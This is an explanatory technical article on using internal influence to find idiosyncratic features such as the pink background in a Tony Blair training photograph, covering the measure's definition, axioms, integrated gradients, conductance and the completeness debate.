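# Testing whether an image classifier has learned an idiosyncratic feature, using internal influence

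## A face classifier that used a pink background

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label for it, such as the name of the person in a photograph. Widely used classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights step by step until it labels the examples correctly. Any detail that predicts the label can affect the weights, even if it does so only by coincidence in those examples. Internal influence measures how strongly a network's output depends on a unit inside the network. Researchers can use it to look for such details and test whether the network's answers depend on them.

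The best-known example comes from *Stolen Memories*, in which Leino and Fredrikson (2019) trained a convolutional network, a kind of neural network designed for images, to recognise faces. One of the training photographs of Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, has a distinctive pink background. They computed which region most influenced the classification "Tony Blair" in that photograph and in three others of him that were not used in training. The most influential region was the pink background in the training photograph and Blair's face in the other three.

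Leino and Fredrikson (2020) presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium because the case is relevant to privacy. If a network recognises Blair by a background that occurs in a single photograph, anyone who can inspect the network has reason to think that photograph was in its training data. The same observation is also useful to anyone who wants to know whether a classifier has learned what its developers meant it to learn.

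The photographs came from *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a public collection of 13,233 images of 5,749 people that Huang, Ramesh and colleagues gathered from news articles on the web. Each image measures 250 by 250 pixels, and most are in colour. The researchers cropped the original pictures using a face detector, so the face usually sits in the middle. Nobody controlled the lighting, pose or setting, so an athlete may appear against one background at a sporting event and another at a news conference.

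### From pixels to a name

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, which give the intensity of red, green and blue at each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over these grids. A filter is a block of weights, say five pixels by five. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights, then adds up the products and a constant. A function called ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero. Each filter produces a new grid, called a *channel* or "feature map", with one number for each position of the filter. A single position in this grid is a *unit*, and its value for a given image is its *activation*.

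Suppose a filter has positive weights on red and negative weights on green. Its channel will activate strongly over a pink wall and not at all over a grey one. It will also activate fairly strongly over skin, which reflects more red than green, so a researcher who names it "the pink channel" after looking at one photograph may be wrong about what it responds to.

Later convolutional layers apply their filters to the previous layer's channels, and their units respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A unit's *receptive field* is the part of the photograph that can affect it. With two layers of five-by-five filters separated by a step that halves the resolution, a unit in the second layer has a receptive field of 14 by 14 pixels, which can lie entirely on the background.

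Limited receptive fields make it possible to draw the kind of picture that showed the pink background. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They choose a layer, rank its units or channels by their influence on the output, and select the top ones. Then they measure how strongly each pixel influences those units and scale its brightness to match, so that the region driving the units stands out. In one example, they asked what made VGG16, a large network that classifies everyday photographs, score "sports car" above "convertible". For most of the cars, the picture from the most influential channel highlighted the top of the car, where the two kinds differ.

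At the end of the network there is one number for each possible label. This number is the *class score*, or *logit*. A function called *softmax* converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people commonly read as probabilities. For scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ the probability of label $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

If Blair has a score of 2, Colin Powell 1 and George W. Bush 0, softmax gives Blair a probability of about 67%. If Powell's score then falls to −1 and the other two scores stay the same, Blair's probability rises to about 84%. A background might therefore raise Blair's probability just by lowering someone else's score, so anyone explaining an output has to decide first whether to explain the score or the probability.

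The *gradient* is the rate at which an output changes when a quantity it depends on changes. If the gradient of Blair's score with respect to some unit is 2, then raising that unit's activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. If the gradient is negative, raising the activation lowers the score. Internal influence is an average of these gradients over a chosen set of points.

### Training data and test data

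Training reduces the network's errors on the *training data*, the labelled photographs that the developers have, but they want a low error on photographs that they do not have yet. In the MIT lecture *NN Generalization*, Isola (2024) explains that training minimises the error on a sample, while the aim is a small error over the whole population from which the sample came. Developers estimate the population error on *test data*, labelled photographs from the same source that they keep out of training. A network *overfits* when it does much better on the training data than on the test data.

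Leino and Fredrikson's privacy experiments include a clear example of a classifier learning an idiosyncratic feature. They used a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with layers of 20 and 50 channels. From 1,140 photographs of five people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, they trained the network on a quarter, about 285, and tested it on another quarter. Averaged over ten runs, it labelled 99.3% of the training photographs and 82.9% of the test photographs correctly.

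A gap of 16 percentage points is good evidence that the network has fitted something that does not carry over to new photographs, but it doesn't show what. A cue like the pink background may not contribute to the gap at all. If no test photograph has such a background, the network can classify every test photograph of Blair correctly by his face, and its test accuracy will be the same as if it had never learned the cue. Finding the cue therefore requires looking inside the network or constructing images that contain it.

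### What makes a feature idiosyncratic

Leino and Fredrikson call a feature *idiosyncratic* when it predicts the label in the training data but not in the population the data came from. In practice the difference is one of degree, and it makes sense to include features that also predict the label in the population, but much less well.

In the paper's own example, every celebrity wears sunglasses in 10% of his or her photographs, so sunglasses don't help identify who is in the picture. But the training data are only a sample, in which one person may wear sunglasses in 30% of the photographs while the others stay at 10%. With five people and equally many photographs of each, a photograph with sunglasses has a 20% chance of showing that person in the population, but a 43% chance (30 in 70) in the training data. The network can learn this difference in training, and it will then favor that person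 whenever sunglasses appear.

The pink background is the extreme case because it occurs in exactly one training photograph, so it perfectly predicts that photograph's label in the training data. Nearly every photograph has some detail that no other in the sample shares, such as a microphone, a crease in a curtain, or the edge of somebody's shoulder. Whether a feature is idiosyncratic depends on the feature and the data. A network may well ignore most of these details, so the interesting question is which ones it learned.

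Idiosyncratic features differ from the cues studied in most research on misleading backgrounds. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset in which most of the waterbirds appear in front of water, and on which networks learn to associate the water with the birds. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) mentions it as a case where the cue is present in a substantial number of training images. The paper defines a spurious correlation as one between variables that are not causally related, so the water and the pink wall are both spurious. However, the water still predicts the label in new photographs from the same source and fails only when the source changes, for instance when somebody photographs a duck in a wood, whereas the pink wall fails on the next photograph of Blair.

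A developer who suspects that a classifier recognizes waterbirds by the water behind them can collect images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, compare error rates across the groups, and rebalance the training data if the rates differ. When a cue occurs only once, there are no groups to compare or rebalance, which Yang and colleagues give as a reason to study rare cues separately.

To create a *backdoor*, an attacker adds a pattern, such as a small yellow square in a corner, to some of the training images and gives all of those images the same label. The aim is for the trained network to give that label to any image with the square. The network may come to depend on the square much as it depends on a pink wall. But the attacker already knows which pattern to test, whereas someone looking for idiosyncratic features must first find a candidate among all the accidental details of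 the training photographs.

### Encoded and used

Once there is a candidate cue, a test has to answer two questions. The first is whether the network encodes the cue in the activations of some unit, channel or combination of them, so that those activations reveal whether the background is pink, and if so, where. The second is whether the output uses the cue, which can be tested by checking whether changing only those activations changes the score for Blair.

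A network can detect a pink background without using it to identify the face. A network trained on colour photographs of faces will very likely have channels that respond to reddish colours, because lips and skin are reddish, and those channels will also respond to a pink wall. Someone could easily read the wall's colour from their activations. But the later layers may give no weight to these channels' activations at the edges of the image, in which case the wall has no effect on the name the network outputs.

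Leino and colleagues tested whether a network's most active units are the ones it uses to classify images. In a layer of 4,096 units in VGG16, they kept some units, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the network could still recognise a given class. When they kept the units with the greatest influence on the class, as few as 1% were enough to match the original network. When they kept the units with the highest average activation, they needed at least half of the layer, and with about 1% the network recognised no images of the class in any case they tried. So the most active units were largely not the ones that the classification depended on. A map of where the network is most active would have been poor evidence about whether the classifier used the background to recognise Blair. The published figure is better evidence because it is based on influence.

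### What the figure shows

The evidence is one figure with four explained photographs. Leino and Fredrikson describe the example as simplistic and meant for illustration, and they base their paper's argument on experiments in which they infer which records a network was trained on. By itself, the figure supports only the claim that, on one training photograph of Blair, the output "Tony Blair" was more sensitive to the background than to the face.

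The paper assumes that the feature is idiosyncratic ("Supposing that the background is unique to this training instance") and reports no check against the other photographs. The assumption may be wrong for this collection. Huang and colleagues removed duplicate copies of the same photograph, partly out of concern that duplicates might cause overfitting, but they kept pictures that different photographers had taken at nearly the same moment from slightly different angles. If the test data include another photograph of Blair in front of the same pink wall, the wall predicts the label there too.

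The contrast between the photographs is also weaker evidence than it looks. The fourth photograph is the only one that was in the training data and the only one with a pink background. The figure doesn't include a pink photograph from outside the training data, or an explanation of the fourth photograph from a network trained without it. Such a network might have highlighted the wall too, simply because a large area of strong colour changes its scores. The highlights on the other three faces also don't prove that the network treats the test photographs as its developers would want. Sunglasses sit on the face, so a highlight there could come from an idiosyncratic feature as easily as from a legitimate one.

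The paper does not identify the layer or unit behind the figure, so it does not show where the network encodes the wall. It also does not report an *ablation*, in which researchers set the responsible unit to zero and observe the effect on the output. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so the wall could quite possibly have the largest influence on the score even if the face alone would have been enough for the label "Tony Blair".

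It is unclear which network produced the figure. For the privacy experiments, Leino and Fredrikson loaded the photographs through scikit-learn, a software library, and their network took 1,850 input values per photograph. According to scikit-learn's guide to the collection, *The Labeled Faces in the Wild face recognition dataset*, that number corresponds to an image 50 pixels high and 37 wide with one value per pixel. The same image in colour would need 5,550 values. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.fetch_lfw_people*, the loader by default averages the three colours into grey. It also crops each photograph to a rectangle around the face, less than a fifth of the original area, to keep classifiers from exploiting the background. The network with the 82.9% test accuracy therefore probably received no colour and very little background. The figure presumably comes from another network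 or from differently prepared photographs, neither of which the paper describes, so the reported accuracies may not apply to it.

Leino and Fredrikson did not show that a pink background raises the classifier's score for Tony Blair in every image, though later accounts have made this stronger claim. Yang and colleagues, who plant rare cues in training images and measure the effect, write in their introduction that the photograph led to a classifier that gave a higher likelihood of "Tony Blair" to all images with pink backgrounds. They add that an adversary could discover the photograph's existence by presenting other people in front of pink. This may be true of the network, but to demonstrate it, Leino and Fredrikson would have had to put the pink background behind other people's faces and record whether the score for Blair went up. Explaining a single photograph cannot replace that test,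 because the layers of a network combine their inputs, and a pink wall might raise the score for Blair only when Blair's face is in front of it.

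## How internal influence is defined

The picture of the pink background depends on a measure that Leino and colleagues defined in 2018 and called *distributional influence*. Leino and Fredrikson later called it *internal influence*. To compute it, a researcher first chooses which output to explain, where to cut the network, and which images to average over.

The *quantity of interest*, $f$, is the output to explain, a single number that the network computes from an image $x$. It may be Blair's score, or Blair's score minus Powell's to explain why the network scored Blair higher than Powell. A *slice* splits this computation into two functions. The first, $h$, computes the activations of the internal units, $z = h(x)$. The second, $g$, computes the quantity of interest from those activations, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. Slices usually fall between two layers, but any split of this form is allowed.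 The *distribution of interest*, $P$, specifies which images to average over and the weight of each. It may contain one photograph, every photograph of Blair, or a whole dataset.

The internal influence of unit $j$ is the derivative of $g$ with respect to that unit's activation, averaged over $P$:

$$\chi_j^s(f,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\!\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigl(h(x)\bigr)\right].$$

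Here $s$ is the slice, and $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}$ is the average over images $x$ drawn from $P$, which is a weighted average when the set of images is finite. The researcher runs each image through $h$, calculates how fast the output changes when only $z_j$ changes, and averages the results. With a single image, the influence is the gradient at that image.

### A network with two channels

An invented network makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Its slice exposes two channels, and each channel gives one number for the whole image instead of a grid. Channel $z_1$ responds to Blair's face and channel $z_2$ to pink. Blair's score is

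$$g(z_1,z_2)=z_1+4\max(0,\;z_2-0.5).$$

The pink channel has no effect on the score until its activation passes 0.5, and each unit above that adds 4 points. A typical test image of Blair has $z=(3,\,0.1)$ and scores 3, all of it from the face. The pink training image shows the face poorly, with $z=(0.5,\,1.5)$, but scores $0.5+4\times 1=4.5$.

On the usual image, raising $z_1$ a little raises the score by the same amount, and raising $z_2$ from 0.1 to 0.11 doesn't change it, so the influences are $(1, 0)$. On the pink image they are $(1, 4)$. If $P$ gives the usual image a weight of 0.9 and the pink image 0.1, the influence of the pink channel is $0.9\times 0+0.1\times 4=0.4$.

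Influence depends just as much on the quantity of interest. If the pink channel raised Powell's score as fast as Blair's, it would still have an influence of 4 on Blair's score for the pink image, but zero influence on the difference between the two scores.

Despite the similar name, *influence functions* are a different tool, which traces predictions back to training examples. An influence function estimates how an output would change if training had given one photograph slightly more weight. If $\theta(\varepsilon)$ stands for the network's weights after training with extra weight $\varepsilon$ on that photograph, the influence function estimates

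$$\left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,f_{\theta(\varepsilon)}(x)\right|_{\varepsilon=0}.$$

Internal influence varies an activation while keeping the trained weights fixed. It can show that a score depends on the pink channel, but not which training photographs led the network to use that channel. An influence function might show that the pink photograph raised another image's Blair score, though we still wouldn't know whether the wall or the face was responsible.

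### Five axioms

Leino and colleagues use a set of axioms to justify averaging gradients rather than activations or something else. The axioms are properties that they think any measure of influence should have, and they prove that only the average gradient has all of them. They took this approach partly from cooperative game theory, where similar axioms justify formulas for the power of each player in a group.

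The first three axioms are about a function's inputs, so they use the simpler notation $\chi_i(f,P)$ for the influence of input $i$. *Linear agreement* covers the easiest case. If

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i x_i,\quad\text{then}\quad \chi_i(f,P)=\alpha_i .$$

In a linear model, an input's influence is its coefficient. For example, if the score is $2x_1+3x_2$, the influences are 2 and 3 for every image, whatever the input values.

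*Distributional marginality* makes the measure depend only on the function's slopes at points that belong to the distribution of interest. If two functions have the same derivative with respect to input $i$, written $\partial_i f$, at all those points, the input has the same influence in both:

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\bigl[\partial_i f_1(x)=\partial_i f_2(x)\bigr]=1\;\Rightarrow\;\chi_i(f_1,P)=\chi_i(f_2,P).$$

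Leino and colleagues want this because a deep network's behaviour away from its data is unpredictable, and they don't want that behaviour to affect the explanation. But the axiom creates a problem for anyone looking for a rare cue. A second network whose Blair score is simply $z_1$ would not depend on pink. On images like the usual one, both networks have gradients of $(1,0)$, so the axiom forces their influences to be equal. Averaging over such images therefore can't reveal which network has learned the cue.

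*Distribution linearity* governs mixtures. If $P$ mixes several distributions $P_a$ with weights $w(a)$, the influence over $P$ is the same mixture of the separate influences:

$$P(x)=\int w(a)\,P_a(x)\,da\;\Rightarrow\;\chi_i(f,P)=\int w(a)\,\chi_i(f,P_a)\,da .$$

The weighted average of 0.4 above is an example. Rare images count in proportion to how rare they are.

Two more axioms extend the measure to units inside the network. *Slice invariance* concerns two slices, $\langle g_1,h_1\rangle$ and $\langle g_2,h_2\rangle$, that both expose unit $j$. Suppose that the unit has the same activation in both for every image, and that setting it to any other value has the same effect on the output:

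$$h_1(x)_j=h_2(x)_j\quad\text{and}\quad g_1(h_1(x)_{-j}\,z_j)=g_2(h_2(x)_{-j}\,z_j).$$

The notation $h(x)_{-j}\,z_j$ means the activations for image $x$ with the $j$-th activation replaced by $z_j$. The axiom requires unit $j$ to have the same influence in both slices. Suppose someone rewrites the invented network so that the face channel has a tenth of its old activation and $g$ multiplies it by ten. The pink channel's influence stays the same, but the face channel's influence rises from 1 to 10. This is consistent with the axiom because the rescaled channel is a different function of the image.

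The *preprocessing* axiom relates the influence of internal units to the influence of inputs. Suppose a function $f_1$ has three inputs, and on every image in $P$ the third equals the sum of the other two. A second function, $f_2$, takes only the first two inputs, adds them in an internal unit, and then does the same computation as $f_1$. The axiom requires the internal unit to have the same influence in $f_2$ as the third input has in $f_1$. More generally, it applies whenever an internal unit perfectly reproduces an input that the other inputs determine.

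### The uniqueness proof

The proof for inputs starts with a distribution $P_a$ that puts all its weight on one point, $a$. Leino and colleagues construct a linear function with the same slope as $f$ in direction $i$ at that point:

$$f'(x)=\partial_i f(a)\,x_i .$$

Treat the two channels of the invented network as the inputs of $g$, and let $a$ be the pink image. For the pink channel, the new function is then $4z_2$. By linear agreement, the influence of input $i$ on $f'$ is its coefficient, here 4. The functions $f$ and $f'$ have the same derivative with respect to input $i$ at $a$, and $P_a$ contains no other point, so by distributional marginality they must also have the same influence. This settles the matter for a single point:

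$$\chi_i(f,P_a)=\partial_i f(a).$$

Every distribution is a mixture of single points, with weight $P(a)$ on each point $a$. Distribution linearity therefore gives the general result,

$$\chi_i(f,P)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\bigl[\partial_i f(a)\bigr].$$

For an internal unit $j$ in a slice $\langle g,h\rangle$, the proof constructs another slice that exposes only the whole image and $z_j$. Its first part is $h'(x)=(x,\,h_j(x))$. Its second part, $g'$, recomputes all the other units from the image, inserts the value it receives for $z_j$, and passes everything to $g$. In this slice, $z_j$ works like an extra input whose value is determined by the image. By preprocessing, its influence as an internal unit equals its influence as an input of $g'$, which is the average of $\partial g/\partial z_j$ over the images by the result for inputs. Because $z_j$ has the same role in both slices, slice invariance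 implies that its influence in the original slice is the same.

The theorem singles out one formula, but the researcher must still choose the quantity and the distribution of interest. The case for the formula also depends on accepting the axioms, and linear agreement is the one that other researchers have reason to dispute. If a score is $2x_1+3x_2$ and an image has $x_1=10$ and $x_2=0$, the axiom gives the second input more influence, even though the first supplied the whole score. Someone who wants to divide the score among the inputs would therefore reject the axiom.

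In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide a prediction among its inputs and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. They argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks that found substantial disagreement, with a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

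### Averaging along a line from zero

In 2020 Leino and Fredrikson needed influences that add up to the score. Their method for finding idiosyncratic features in a linear model uses the model's weights. A unit deep inside a network has no single weight on the output, so they wanted to use its influence instead. This requires the influences to behave like the weights of a linear model that gives the same output as the network for the image being examined.

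This condition is called *efficiency* or *completeness*. It requires a *baseline*, a reference point $z^0$ from which to measure each activation. A unit's *contribution* is its influence multiplied by the change in its activation from the baseline, and the contributions must add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_j \chi_j\,(z_j-z_j^0)=g(z)-g(z^0).$$

Gradients at the image itself generally fail this test. For the pink image, multiplying them by the activations gives $1\times 0.5+4\times 1.5=6.5$, but the score is 4.5. The calculation counts 4 points per unit of pink starting from zero, but pink adds nothing to the score until the channel reaches 0.5.

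Leino and Fredrikson solve the problem by using a uniform distribution of interest over the straight line from a baseline of zero to $z$ within the internal layer. For the pink image, the activations along this line are $(0.5t,\,1.5t)$ as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The face channel's gradient is 1 throughout. The pink channel's activation passes 0.5 at $t=1/3$, so its gradient is 0 for the first third of the line and 4 for the rest, an average of $8/3$. The face channel therefore contributes $0.5\times 1=0.5$ and the pink channel contributes $1.5\times 8/3=4$, for a total of 4.5.

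| | Usual test image | Pink training image |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (face, pink) | (3, 0.1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Blair score | 3 | 4.5 |
| Influence at the image | (1, 0) | (1, 4) |
| Influence along the line from zero | (1, 0) | (1, 8/3) |
| Contributions | 3 and 0 | 0.5 and 4 |

The sum comes out right because of the chain rule. As $t$ increases, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g(tz)=\sum_j z_j\left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{tz},$$

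and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(z)-g(0)$ on the left and the sum of the contributions on the right. The gradient has to exist at almost every point of the line. In the invented network it fails to exist only where the pink channel equals 0.5, which does no harm. Less convenient cases occur, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that networks with ReLU or max functions do not always have the gradients that such integrals need. If a network outputs the larger of two activations, for example, its gradient does not exist anywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

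With a zero baseline, the influences give a linear approximation of the network. For the pink image, this is $z_1+\tfrac{8}{3}z_2$, which reproduces the score of 4.5 exactly. For the usual test image, the same formula would give about 3.27 instead of the correct 3, so each image needs an approximation with its own weights.

However, most points on the line may not correspond to any image. Halfway to the pink image, the activations are $(0.25,\,0.75)$. In a real layer with hundreds of channels, there may be no photograph that halves every activation at once or sets them all to zero. Leino and Fredrikson write their integral over activations that some input produces, but they give no reason to think that every point on the line is such an activation.

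Leino and colleagues had raised this objection in 2018 against *integrated gradients*, a method that averages gradients along a line between two images, because its axioms do not restrict it to the distribution of real inputs. However, their 2018 paper also lists a line between a baseline and an image as a possible distribution of interest, so the definition allows the 2020 choice. Distributional marginality still holds, but it now refers to points on the line, where the network's behaviour may be a poor guide to how it treats photographs.

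In the invented network, these artificial points don't affect each channel's contribution. Each channel adds a separate term to the score, so pink contributes 4 along any path from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5,1.5)$. When one channel's effect depends on another, the points on the path can change each channel's contribution.

### Conductance

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients as a way to divide a prediction among the pixels of an image. Plain gradients can miss an input's contribution because a network's output can level off. The paper's example is the function $1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a method based on it gives $x$ no credit for the rise. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$,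 which includes the part where the output was still rising. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to internal units. The *conductance* of unit $j$ is the part of the pixels' contributions that passes through it:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

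The formula takes both derivatives at the partly brightened image $x(\alpha)=x'+\alpha(x-x')$. The first measures how the output responds to the unit, and the second measures how the unit responds to a pixel. Without the sum over $i$, the formula gives a single pixel's contribution through the unit. A researcher could use this to check whether the pink channel's contribution comes from the wall or the skin.

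Computing conductance this way was slow, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. If one moves the sum inside the integral, the terms $(x_i-x_i')\,\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ add up to the rate at which the unit's activation changes as the image brightens. Therefore

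$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{d\,h_j(x(\alpha))}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice, a program brightens the image in small steps. At each step it multiplies the gradient for the unit by the change in the unit's activation, then adds up the products. Shrikumar and colleagues also tried DeepLIFT, an older method that compares activations with those for a reference image and needs no integral. On a small network for handwritten digits, DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds, while conductance with ten steps took 564. But DeepLIFT can give different results for two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

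Leino and Fredrikson's 2020 version of internal influence and conductance both satisfy completeness, and both follow a path to the image's activations. The path for internal influence is a straight line in the internal layer, while conductance uses the curve that the activations follow as the picture goes from black to full brightness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that a unit's activation may rise and fall again along this curve. Every point on the curve comes from an actual input, though a photograph at a tenth of its brightness is not very typical of the training data. If a black image gives the invented network activations of $(0,0)$, the conductances for the pink image are again 0.5 and 4.

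In the version of their paper for the ICLR conference, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) give an argument against straight lines in the internal layer. They consider a network that multiplies two inputs, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients gives each input half of the output. Now suppose that the hidden layer computes $y_1=x_1^2$ and $y_2=x_2$, and that the rest of the network computes $\sqrt{y_1}\,y_2$, which is the same product. Each hidden unit depends on one input only, so it would be natural for each to receive a half as well. A straight line in the hidden layer gives $y_1$ a third and $y_2$ two thirds. (The paper's own calculation leaves out a factor of one half and gives $y_1$ two thirds, but its conclusion is unaffected.)

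This is a good reason to prefer conductance when the contributions of pixels and units must agree. It matters less for Leino and Fredrikson's work, because they needed a linear model of the layers above the slice and did not assign contributions to pixels.

### The dispute over completeness

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that a measure of importance should account for the whole prediction, with no positive or negative evidence lost between layers. They also test such measures on simple examples where the right answer seems obvious.

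In one of these, the output again levels off. The network computes $y=2x$ and then $\min(y,1)$ (the paper prints "max", but the example needs "min"). At $x=1$ the gradient with respect to $y$ is zero, even though $y$ produced the entire output. A cap could hide an idiosyncratic feature in the same way. Suppose the invented network capped the pink term at 3 points. The pink image would then score 3.5, and the pink channel's influence at the image would be zero because the channel would be past the cap. Along the line from zero, its average influence would be 2 and its contribution $1.5\times 2=3$. The example is therefore a strong objection to using the gradient at a single image, but it doesn't apply to internal influence averaged along a line.

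Dhamdhere and colleagues use their second example to criticize internal influence itself. A network turns $x$ into $y=-x$ and outputs $y$. For $x=1$ and a baseline of 0, the output is $-1$, but the internal influence of $y$ is $+1$ on any path. They consider it highly undesirable for the influence of a layer's only unit to have the opposite sign from the output. The conductance of $y$ is $-1$, the same as the output.

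The two numbers are compatible because raising $y$ raises the output, but $y$ is lower than at the baseline. The invented network shows the same pattern if the usual test image is the baseline for the pink one. Going from $(3,\,0.1)$ to $(0.5,\,1.5)$ raises the score by 1.5. Pink contributes 4, and the face contributes $-2.5$ because much less of it is visible, even though the influence of the face channel is $+1$. With activations that are never negative and a baseline of zero, as in Leino and Fredrikson's method, a contribution cannot have the opposite sign from the influence along the line.

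Shrikumar and colleagues object that internal influence ignores how large a unit's activations are. Rescaling the face channel to a tenth of its activation, as in the example for slice invariance, multiplies its influence by ten but leaves its contribution unchanged. Ranking units by influence alone may therefore put a unit near the top merely because its activations are small. Dhamdhere and colleagues also found in experiments that conductance predicted the effect of removing a unit better than internal influence did.

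Leino and colleagues reply that *attribution* divides the output among the units, whereas influence describes how sensitive the output is to each unit. They see no reason why sensitivities should add up to the output. They add that even in game theory, where the idea of dividing a total comes from, one of two well-known indices of voting power does not satisfy completeness, and which index is appropriate depends on how independent the voters are. They suspect that attribution and influence are useful for different applications. Two years later, two of the five researchers adopted completeness for an application that needed it.

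Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it. As *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, integrating along any other path from the baseline to the image also satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that such path methods are the only ones to satisfy completeness and three other axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and colleagues took "path methods" to mean averages over paths on which no input ever reverses direction, and showed that the first claim is false on that reading. The theorem behind the claim assumes that raising an input never lowers the output, which is not true of neural networks. They repaired the claim by adding another axiom, and also cite work showing that other paths satisfy all the original axioms.

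The attributions can depend heavily on how the output is divided among the inputs, as an example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. The output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is $(0,0)$, and the inputs are $(1,3)$. Along the straight line from the baseline to $(1,3)$, the first input is always the smaller one, so it receives the whole output of 1 and the second receives nothing. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs from their baseline values one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

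The choice could matter a great deal for a suspected cue. Suppose the first input is the face channel and the second is the pink channel, in a network that gives Blair a high score only when both are active. On this image, the pink channel's influence is zero, both at the image and along the line, and so is its contribution. Yet setting the pink channel to zero would remove the entire score.

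## Measuring influence for a suspected cue

The definition of internal influence leaves the output, the layer and the images to the researcher. A pink wall that tops the ranking under one set of choices can be missing from it under another, so it is best to choose with the suspected cue in mind and to write the choices down before looking at any results. A test for one cue goes as follows:

1. State the cue and the class it is supposed to favour, for example "a pink background raises the score for Tony Blair".
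2. Collect images of the class with the cue and without it.
3. Choose the quantity of interest, the layer and the distribution of interest.
4. Compute the influence of each unit in the layer, and combine the units of each channel into one number.
5. Rank the channels.
6. Map the top channels back to the pixels to see which part of the image drives them.
7. Compare the images that have the cue with ordinary ones.

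Stating the cue in advance matters because almost any highlighted region of a photograph looks meaningful afterwards. If a researcher predicts that the wall will stand out, the measurement can show that the prediction was wrong.

Collecting the images is hard when only one photograph contains the cue. The ordinary photographs should resemble that one in other ways, such as pose and face size, or the comparison will pick up those differences too. Photographs of other people in front of pink walls can also show whether the same channel raises the score for Blair when he is not in the picture. If there are none, a researcher can make some by editing images.

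### Which output to explain

Leino and colleagues require the quantity of interest to be continuous and differentiable. This excludes the predicted name, because it changes abruptly from one person to another. The usual choices are a class score, a softmax probability, or the difference between two class scores.

Their sports car example shows how much the choice of output to explain can matter. They ranked the units of *conv4_1*, the eighth of VGG16's thirteen convolutional layers, for a photograph labeled "sports car". When they explained the output for "sports car" alone, the two most influential units responded to a wheel and to the side of the car, which convertibles also have. When they explained the output for "sports car" minus the output for "convertible", the most influential unit responded to the region with the hard top.

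Measuring influence on the difference between two people's scores can help isolate a cue. Blair's score may depend on channels that respond to a dark suit and tie, but these channels raise the scores of all the politicians in the collection, so subtracting Powell's score removes most of their influence. The difference also reveals a wall that helps Blair only by lowering Powell's score, which an analysis of Blair's score alone would miss. However, the result depends on whose score is subtracted. A wall might separate Blair from Powell but not from Bush, so it makes sense to repeat the measurement for each of the other people or to subtract the average of their scores.

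Probabilities are a poor choice for memorised images. With two classes, Blair's probability $p$ depends only on the difference $d$ between his score and Powell's, and its derivative with respect to unit $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_j}=p\,(1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial z_j}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p=0.5$, 0.09 when $p=0.9$, and about 0.001 when $p=0.999$. The gradient is therefore close to zero for an image the network classifies with near certainty, even if the scores depend strongly on the unit. Training raises the probability of the correct label on the training images, so the images with the smallest gradients will often be the memorised ones.

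Suppose the invented network with a face channel and a pink channel gives Blair a probability of 0.999 on the pink training image and 0.8 on an ordinary test image, and neither channel affects Powell's score. The pink channel's influence on Blair's score is 4 for the pink image, and the face channel's is 1 for the ordinary image. Their influences on Blair's probability are 0.004 and 0.16. Measuring influence on the probability instead of the score therefore makes the pink channel look one-fortieth as important as the face channel, rather than four times as important.

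Within a single image, the factor is the same for every channel, so with two classes it doesn't change the ranking. With more classes it can. The derivative of Blair's probability $p_B$ is then

$$\frac{\partial p_B}{\partial z_j}=p_B\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{\partial s_B}{\partial z_j}-\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial z_j}\right),$$

which weights each comparison between Blair and a rival by the rival's probability. If Blair has a score of 2, Powell 1 and Bush 0, a channel that separates Blair from Powell counts about 2.7 times as much as one that separates him equally well from Bush. These weights vary from one photograph to the next, which makes comparisons between photographs harder to interpret.

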